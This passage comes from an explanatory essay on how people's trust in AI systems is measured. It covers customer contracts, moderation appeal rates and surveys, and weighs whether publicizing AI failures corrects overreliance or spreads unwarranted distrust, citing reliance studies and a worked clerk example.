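Rejecting correct output can be just as dangerous. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

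Customers' contracts are a poor measure of their trust. Roseville kept its cameras despite their false alerts, while Los Angeles let its agreement with the same company lapse over data ownership. Many hospitals kept the first Epic sepsis model for years after the Michigan study. They may have trusted it, ignored its alerts, or not yet found time to replace it. Some customers can't cancel. The Evolv settlement, for example, let only certain schools do so.

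Users of social networks rarely appeal moderation decisions, but this is not evidence that they trust the platforms. Eight large platforms reported 630 million moderation decisions in the EU over half a year, or about 2.5 billion over two years at that rate. Users appealed 165 million decisions in about two years, so they probably contest fewer than one in ten. Some users accept the decision, and spammers may open a new account instead. Others may expect nothing from an appeal, even though platforms reverse 30% of the decisions that users appeal.

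General surveys can't settle the matter either. When people are asked whether they trust "AI" rather than a particular system, their answers can't be compared with an accuracy figure. Chicago's vote on replacing ShotSpotter was more specific. Most voters favored replacing it, so years of public argument about ShotSpotter had not turned most of them against gunshot detection.

### Whether publicizing failures helps

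Some argue that publicizing failures corrects excessive trust. Vendors' figures lead customers to rely more on a system before they have seen any results, and users often miss errors without help. A published audit can give them the feedback they lack. Others worry that bad publicity makes people distrust systems that work and return to worse human judgment. The studies by Dietvorst and colleagues and by Longoni and colleagues support this concern.

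The same general warning can have both effects, because it reduces reliance on good and bad systems alike. In the earlier example, the software was right in 22 of its disagreements with the clerk and wrong in 12. A clerk who accepted its advice in half of those disagreements, without being able to tell good advice from bad, would gain 11 right answers and lose 6, for a net gain of 5. A general warning that halved the clerk's reliance would do harm by halving this gain. If the software had been right in 12 disagreements and wrong in 22, the clerk would have had a net loss of 5 right answers, and the same warning would have helped by halving the loss.

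Warnings that help people recognize a system's mistakes would be useful, but they are hard to design. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, asked 234 people to debug an AI system so that they would learn when to rely on it. The participants instead relied on it less, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 7 reported that an intervention made reliance more appropriate, 5 reported a negative effect and 6 reported no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so professionals may respond differently.

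The case for publishing failures is still stronger than the case for silence, which leaves customers with only the vendor's figure and protects bad products as well as good ones. The risk of spreading distrust is a reason for reports to specify the product, version, conditions of use, and error rate of whatever people would use instead. Longoni and colleagues' results suggest that telling readers how much such systems differ could prevent much of that distrust from spreading. But their participants answered right after reading a single article, and the effect may be weaker for people who see stories about failing AI every week.
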